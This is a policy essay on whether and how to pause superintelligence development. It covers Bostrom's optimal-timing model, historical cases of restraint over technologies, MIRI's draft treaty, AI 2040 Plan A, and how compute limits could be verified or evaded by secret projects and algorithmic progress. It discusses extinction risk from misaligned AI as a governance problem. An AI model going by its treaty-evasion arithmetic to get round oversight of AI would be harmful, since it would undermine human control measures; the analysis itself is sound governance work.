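The argument so far rests on the assumption that a slower path would be better if everyone took it, which Bostrom questions. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to be built.

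In his model, they have 40 years left on average, which he represents as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Were the only choice now or never, launching now would increase life expectancy as long as the extinction risk x satisfied

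(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once it reaches 19%. The table shows how long that means waiting in several cases.

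| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching at once is often best when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is also short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is longest when research moves at a speed between these extremes, or when the risk starts very high.

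A later version of the model adds a burst of safety progress once researchers can study a finished system. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause at that point lasts between about four months and four years in the eight scenarios he tried. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, because only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% instead lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The true answer is probably between the two, because the lower rate is right for the next few years but today's people will die faster as they grow old.

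Counting future generations changes the result much more, since they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while waiting, and found that launching could be rational at a risk of a few percent. Carlsmith puts those other dangers at roughly 0.1% a year. At that rate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than about 0.1 percentage points, which he thinks would be easy for at least several years.

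In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people would never trade a large chance of everyone's death for a chance to live a thousand years. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse considering only people alive today, and meant to work out one part of a fuller moral view.

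This defence of the paper is fair, but it leaves little support for using the paper's waiting times as policy. The paper's point that delay harms people still holds. Old and sick people would lose the most, and many of them would die before a 20-year halt ended.

### Pausing later, or never starting again

The advice to hurry and then pause works only if someone is able to pause at the end. A leading developer could use up its lead on extra safety work, and Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months allows a pause of only a few months, much shorter than the pause that is often best in the model. Hurrying may also leave several rivals close together, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting.

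Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that one successful pause would make another likelier, and that people cannot wait for the exact moment of danger because stopping takes time. Nobody has tested either prediction on AI, but the point about delay seems right. Rival governments would need time to negotiate an agreement, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

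Another fear is that a temporary halt would never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if nobody procrastinates, the decision may always belong to people who are neither very old nor very ill and would rather wait for a safer launch. A worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because no country could continue development and show the others what they were missing.

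Strict conditions for lifting a halt could have the same effect. Some advocates want formal proof of safety or overwhelming expert agreement, and Carlsmith thinks standards this high could prolong a halt after it had begun to do more harm than good. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence set no date for checking whether its conditions had been met.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades even if governments wanted it to, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that AI needs. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt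 would probably slow the improvement in methods by limiting experiments, though automated AI research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a halt of a few years is feasible, and that those would be the most valuable years anyway.

A halt could fail if careful countries obeyed it for decades while careless ones worked in secret. This would combine two outcomes that are hard to believe in together, that a halt would quickly collapse and that it would last forever. Preventing it would take far more surveillance than watching large data centres, and both Carlsmith and Bostrom fear what a government could do with that surveillance.

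Governments could reduce the risk that a halt becomes permanent by writing an end date into the agreement, so that anyone who wanted to continue it would have to argue for it again. But companies could stockpile chips and new methods during the halt, then release much more capable systems the day it expired. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability and specify what evidence would allow the next step. This avoids a single restart date and gives developers a reason to work on safety during the halt, but rival governments would have to agree on who judges the evidence.

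## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or not

Bostrom and Carlsmith, arguing mainly from incentives, both expect competition to end most halts eventually. History provides a different kind of evidence, because people have tried to stop or slow many technologies. Some attempts collapsed within a few years, while others have lasted for decades.

### The claim that nobody can stop a technology

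Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. According to Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, the strong version claims that a society's technical base shapes everything else about it and that changes in technology are the main source of social change. Someone could believe both claims and still think that people choose which technologies to develop. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul denied that they do. He argued that each invention makes others possible, that people everywhere want to use new inventions, and that organised groups of scientists and engineers are always looking for the next one. While all three conditions hold, somebody will make each invention soon after it becomes possible, and one person's refusal changes very little.

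Winner thinks Ellul was wrong to describe discovery as an orderly accumulation of knowledge, but he takes Ellul's main worry seriously. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said he could argue against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Winner also gives a good example of a society that lacked Ellul's second condition, a general desire to use inventions. Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, and the ancient world used them as a toy and a piece of stage machinery.

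Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture would be false if people could not develop one of these capabilities however long they tried, or if they could but never did. It sets no date, and Bostrom points out that people may never use a capability they have. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991. Since the conjecture allows a delay of about 170 years, it is not an argument against a ten-year halt.

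Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much bolder claim in *The future of AI is already written*, comparing humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but never keep from reaching the valley floor. They founded Mechanize to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult separately discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

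This is good evidence that one inventor giving up will change little. It is much weaker evidence about laws, because no government tried to stop Bell or Gray. But Barnett and colleagues accept that some bans work. Their more defensible claim is that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but failed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

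### The case that people do hold back

The best-known call to give up dangerous technologies is a 2000 Wired article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and thought shields against them would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the US decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but terrorists or hostile states could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them.

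Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to give up than weapons, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private companies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better answer than giving the technologies up.

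Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that holding back technologies is common. US regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. However, penicillin was delayed because hardly anyone was working on it, whereas many people are working on AI. Grace's better point is that a ten-year delay is valuable, even though people often dismiss delays that cannot last forever.

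In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collected technologies that governments dropped even though they had looked strategically promising. The Soviet Union cancelled an early internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Fear of the technology explains only some of Maas's cases. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills.

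### Gene splicing, cloning and edited babies

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They were the people who most wanted to use the technique, but in 1974 an international group of them halted some of their own experiments because they feared for human life. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to continue under restrictions. The guidelines that followed ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

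Winner, writing soon afterwards, called the halt "predictably" short-lived. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that the biologists accepted restrictions partly to make government oversight seem less necessary. But a short halt was enough for them to agree on precautions before anyone did the most worrying experiments. They relied on one another to observe the halt. A scientist who cheated would have had to publish the results to get credit, which would have revealed the breach.

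Human cloning looked harder to stop. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton halted federal funding for research on cloning people, and most countries banned it. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* collects predictions that these restrictions would fail. The physicist Richard Seed declared in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001, *Wired* predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months, and the president of a cloning company insisted that it was already happening. More than twenty years later, no human clone has been confirmed.

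Karpf thinks the forecasters misunderstood how science works. The Dolly team needed 277 attempts, so a secret project would have required a team of researchers willing to deceive their university and risk their careers. Morrison (2025) describes how illnesses in cloned animals also helped turn people against cloning. Sandberg's simpler explanation is that very few people want a clone. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so a ban that has held for one generation proves little. Cloning is therefore a weak test of whether people can resist a truly tempting technology, but it shows that experts can be wrong even when they are confident a technology is inevitable.

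Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that future generations inherit, is more tempting. Parents might pay a lot for healthier children, and Grace thinks it would make countries more competitive. Yet countries barely pursue it, and they didn't need to coordinate explicitly to hold back. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo, announcing in 2018 that babies had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In The Guardian in July 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely called him the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans. However, the world learned what he had done because he wanted recognition for it, and nobody can rule out that someone more secretive has done the same.

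### Biological and nuclear weapons

States wanted biological weapons for war, so giving them up was a harder test. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them but provided no inspections, relying on governments to report on themselves. The Soviet Union joined and went on developing the weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. This was one of the largest known cases of cheating, though Joy cites the giving up of biological weapons as a "shining example" of relinquishment.

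The convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might have revealed companies' proprietary information, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a close parallel with the difficulty of checking military AI. Even so, the ban has had some effect. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, and Sandberg thinks the strong taboo still limits the spread of such weapons. Grace raises the possibility that the weapons' limited usefulness also helped.

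Nuclear weapons are the best example for people who think powerful technologies can't be stopped. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, based on a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning. One lesson they draw is that rivals will not think a proposal is fair if it locks in one country's lead.

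Efforts to stop the bomb from spreading went better. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Sweden could have built them by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) attributes the decision to the cost, growing public opposition, and doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the materials and equipment needed for a bomb. Iran began a secret programme anyway, and an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. International inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. In both the Soviet and Iranian cases, the first warning of cheating came from people with inside knowledge.

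Limits on testing also had some effect. Nuclear tests are hard to hide because they release radioactivity that other countries can measure. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, thinks test bans probably helped keep bombs from becoming more powerful, since the largest nuclear explosion in history took place in 1961. Public pressure also reduced testing in 1989, when protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 scheduled tests, according to Harrison.

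All of these limits came after the leading powers had the bomb. They kept most countries from acquiring it and may have limited its size. A similar record with superintelligence would mean at least two governments or companies had built it before the restrictions began to work.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s, and no American reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023. Utilities had wanted to build many more, but public opposition led to ever stricter safety rules, which raised construction costs tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Regulators did not have to search for secret violations because a company cannot hide a power station.

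The slowdown also reinforced itself, because companies that built fewer plants learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed expensive. Heninger notes that even countries with new plants still use designs from before 1970, although American rules never applied in those countries. This suggests that if the leading country slows an industry, the work will not simply move abroad. But countries can also make very different choices, as when France kept building plants while Italy banned them.

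A fair objection is that nuclear power had good substitutes. Much of its benefit would also have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and no company could have charged them for it. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is this kind of uncertainty about who would have gained.

### Which cases end up on the list

Grace, Maas and AI Impacts all looked for cases of restraint and found them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of its effects on others. Such a list can disprove the claim that restraint never works, but it can't show how often restraint works. Barnett and colleagues choose mostly failures, such as the attempts to censor the printing press, so their list has the opposite bias. Measuring the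 success rate would require a list of every serious attempt at restraint, regardless of outcome.

People also forget technologies that nobody built. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it was, because weapons that spread are better known than weapons that were cancelled. Undiscovered cheating makes restraint look more common than it was. Someone making a list in 1980 might have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, when it was still developing them in secret.

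The strength of the incentive to pursue a technology is often a guess as well. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented many of the experiments that would show whether it works. Some of the research is also cursory. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, says he spent only a few hours on each of his historical cases.

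### How AI compares

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The table gives rough judgments on these points for the six cases and for advanced AI in December 2026.

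| Technology | Profit for developers | Military value | Visibility | Who had to hold back | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in 1974 | Low at first | Uncertain | Low | A small group of scientists | Skill |
| Human cloning | Low | Low | Low | Specialist laboratories | Skill and many failed attempts |
| Heritable gene editing | Possibly high | Uncertain | Low | Laboratories and clinics | Skill |
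| Biological weapons | Low | Disputed | Low | Governments | Skill |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | High for tests, lower for production | Governments | Uranium and plutonium |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Low | Very high | Utilities, country by country | Money and permits |
| Advanced AI | Very high | High | High for data centres, low for software | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Advanced chips |

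AI is the only technology in the table that combines very high profits with high military value. Maas writes that past restraint was easier partly because of long development paths with no profitable products along the way. AI companies, however, earn money from each new model and can spend it on the next one. If Barnett and his co-founders are right that bans fail when a technology has overwhelming advantages, AI is the sort of technology this would apply to.

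*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) also finds AI less favourable than past arms-control successes on most of eight dimensions. Its "Tragedy Index" ranks AI as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking is only as reliable as the scores Dasdan chose, but it agrees with the table.

The small number of AI developers is more encouraging. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity, always spread eventually. Harrison replies that individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, while a handful of very rich companies build the most capable AI. A government can regulate so few companies, and they depend on chips that only a few firms can make. This gives AI a physical bottleneck somewhat like the one that slowed the spread of nuclear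 weapons.

How easily outsiders can detect a violation depends on what a ban covers. They can find a large data centre, but AI Impacts points out that they may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses. This is a strong objection to banning AI in general, but it is weaker against a ban on training systems above some level of capability, which would still allow most uses.

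Timing matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, much as people copied encryption software in the 1990s. Heninger argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop one from spreading. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly recommends that governments prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be prohibitively difficult.

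AI may also leave less room for error. Most past bans failed to stop everyone, and the world survived. As AI Impacts observes, someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Restrictions as effective as those on nuclear weapons could still fail to prevent superintelligence, though they would have a better chance of delaying it for the few years that Carlsmith thinks feasible.

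## Whether an international halt could be checked and enforced

People who want an international halt to AI hope that governments could control AI through computer chips, as they control nuclear weapons through uranium and plutonium. Training a leading AI system takes data, methods and compute, the computing power that chips supply. Anyone can copy data and methods in minutes, but chips must be manufactured, shipped and kept powered. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) gives two more reasons to focus on compute: inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

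### Why chips are the usual point of control

Few companies can make AI chips. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own emerging supply chain, but a country would find it hard to build one in secret.

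Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home. Hundreds of thousands of them use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Smaller sites are easier to hide but take longer to train a model. The table uses calculations by Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their top speed.

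| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to do 10^22 operations | Time to do 10^24 operations | Chance of hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Very low |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Low |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Fairly high |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | High |

The United States already uses chips as a point of control by limiting their sale to China. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls these limits "incredibly successful" and attributes Chinese laboratories' progress to their talent, to loopholes and to copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in the limits. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A halt would need much tighter control, because 100,000 missing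 chips could do 10^24 operations in an afternoon.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people go on using the systems they already have. The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the first limit, and anyone can download many of them.
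- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 operations has to show officials the code and the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so these limits would prohibit anyone from training an equally capable model from scratch in the same way. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

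Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Someone with only 16 chips would need two years to reach the main limit (see table). Each country would have 120 days to register its chips, would update the list every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any. The appendix on finding chips has a less optimistic timeline than the legal text, allowing two years to track down the smallest clusters.

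Inspectors could also demand to see suspicious places. A country would have to admit them within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But an Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at the start would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, and both countries could still use spies and satellites to watch each other, but the veto is still a serious gap in an agreement between governments that expect each other to cheat.

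The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it easier to spread training over many small sites, or lead to better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. They would interview researchers, track where those researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to watch. Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

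A researcher who broke the rules would face penalties under national law, and the draft cites the fines and prison terms in American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent. A country that broke them could lose its AI chips or face sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, or those of a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

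### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a rival proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised as delaying superintelligence to 2040. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes only good choices and every other government pursues its own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the text, sets out the main steps:

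1. In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They declare their chips and move them to data centres that both can audit.
2. After a temporary stop to all new training, companies start again in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
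4. Around 2040, if they are confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The last date is flexible. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, including the values they try to give them, while customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then see which methods look dangerous, and companies would have less reason to race for a secret advantage. Companies would not release the models themselves, because a secret project could use them to speed up its research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that, without limits, expert-level AI could lead to superintelligence in two months.

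MIRI's draft is close to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, a nearly complete stop. The project respects that option but expects it to collapse within about a decade, leaving rivals to race again in worse conditions. It notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted only about thirty years. Whether to choose Plan S therefore depends on how long a deal would hold, and on whether expert-level AI would help solve alignment or would itself be too dangerous. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, while Scher and colleagues consider 10% unacceptable.

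Plan A would also take away much of people's leverage. In the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" that the state pays from the proceeds of AI. This is the one-sided dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. People could still vote, and Kokotajlo hopes that spreading AI among many companies and countries would stop anyone from dominating them. But if the alignment research failed, people could no longer threaten to strike.

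### What inspectors could check now

To check a halt, governments could start by finding large data centres and counting their chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, some of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspectors can also confirm that a machine is switched off. Checking what a running machine is doing is harder, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' queries.

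One approach is to slow the links between machines enough to make training impractical while still letting the machines answer customers. Answering customers mostly means sending text, while training with today's standard methods requires machines to constantly exchange updates to the whole model. Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers, each taking up one byte, and inspectors replace the fast cables with links that carry 10 megabytes a second. Sending a single full update would take about 28 hours, and training requires many thousands of updates, but a page of text would still arrive almost at once. Methods that exchange updates less often would weaken this check, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on them.

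Inspectors could also have the operator keep a record of every job, then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If they rerun one job in 10,000, an operator who disguises 50,000 training jobs as customer requests has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. But the inspectors would need access to software, and perhaps to private data, that companies and armies want to keep secret.

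The most convenient solution would be chips that securely report where they are and what they are doing, but no chip made today could be trusted to do this if a determined government tried to defeat it. Scher and colleagues think such chips would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were off. American regulators similarly keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Plan A relies partly on monitoring equipment that engineers could add to a data centre, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take only one or two years. Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

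These estimates depend on the work being funded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that most of the specific problems had received little or no attention by early 2025. Ordinary computer security does not cover a case where the chip designer, the manufacturer, the data centre and its customers all conspire to fool an inspector on their government's orders. Funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of solutions, and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. After the research, expert attackers would still need to test the equipment before mass production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes the field as being at an early stage and gives only rough timelines.

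The task has become harder since then. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research. If a halt left such systems running, inspectors would also have to check that nobody was using them to invent better AI. Companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows whether similar monitoring could catch forbidden research, especially if the company itself was doing it.

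### How better methods weaken a limit

Algorithmic progress is the biggest technical problem for a long halt. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 operations, but each year better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given result to a third. After t years, a run at the limit does the work that once took 3^t times as many operations. It matches a run 100 times larger when

3^t = 100, which means t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

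After 4.2 years, a developer who obeyed the rule could build what had taken 10^26 operations when the treaty began. Small runs would improve just as much, so someone with 16 chips could, without anyone's permission, do in a week what had originally taken 10^24 operations.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' results from many tests on a single scale and compares them with the compute used to train the models. Its central estimate is sixfold, with a very wide range.

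| Yearly improvement in methods | Where the figure comes from | Time until a capped run matches one 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Never |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Its estimate for the most efficient models | 2.1 years |
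| 50-fold | Highest estimate in its main range | 1.2 years |

Falling prices also suggest rapid improvement. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures the cost of running AI and partly reflects cheaper chips, so it cannot simply replace the sixfold rate in the calculation. But it matters for any halt that leaves existing systems in use, because the same chips could do more AI work every year.

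All these rates describe periods without a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect slower progress under a limit, because many of the gains appear only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that methods improved 22,000-fold over ten years, but in runs of 10^16 operations the gain could be as small as 20-fold. The paper also attributes 72% of the improvement (measured logarithmically) at the scale of 2023's leading models to one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A limit might therefore last longer than the average rates suggest, then fail suddenly when someone finds another such design.

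This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They dislike restricting research, but without it, home computers might eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Plan A also tries to slow the improvement of methods and gets most of its progress from additional chips, but it requires companies to publish what they discover. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers should instead be forbidden to share new ideas, because most of their advances came from sharing them, as Google did with the transformer.

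One of the plan's authors replied that such a rule would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant raised a harder problem. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret without the other detecting it. Limits on research therefore work best if they prevent the discovery, because once two rival governments know of the method, keeping it from everyone else does little to make them trust each other.

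### Secret projects

Plan A estimates that the two countries would find about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by locating huge data centres and following sales records. It then assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them as dangerously as it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends heavily on the deal slowing the improvement of methods. A comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts a secret project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. To match those laboratories, the project would need methods 30 times better, which would take 3.1 years if methods improved threefold each year and 1.9 years if they improved sixfold. It would still be far from building superintelligence, so the ten-year estimate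 could be right. But the secret team could read everything that honest companies had to publish. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

A secret project also needs staff, and people with inside knowledge gave the first warnings about the Soviet and Iranian weapons programmes. MIRI's draft would cancel contracts that forbid staff to report violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. This could work well against a company, where many employees might share the fear of superintelligence. A government could choose loyal staff and isolate them, as the Soviet Union did for years with its biological weapons. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a project as large as those at today's leading companies, but a much poorer chance of catching a small, slow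 one.

### The jump when limits end

A halt may also make the period after it more dangerous, because companies could stockpile chips while the limits hold. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it would grow about 3,000-fold in five years. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the first large run after a five-year halt could be equivalent to one with about 750,000 times the compute of the last run before it. This is close to a worst case, because companies that could not sell better models would buy fewer chips and do less research.

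In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the deal would pause improvements in software while countries built up enormous amounts of compute. He compares this to a city holding back a fire while filling its streets with wooden structures. He accepts that the compute could help with safety research, but he worries that the stockpile would remove a protection against an explosive advance in AI, since a shortage of compute might have prevented one without the deal.

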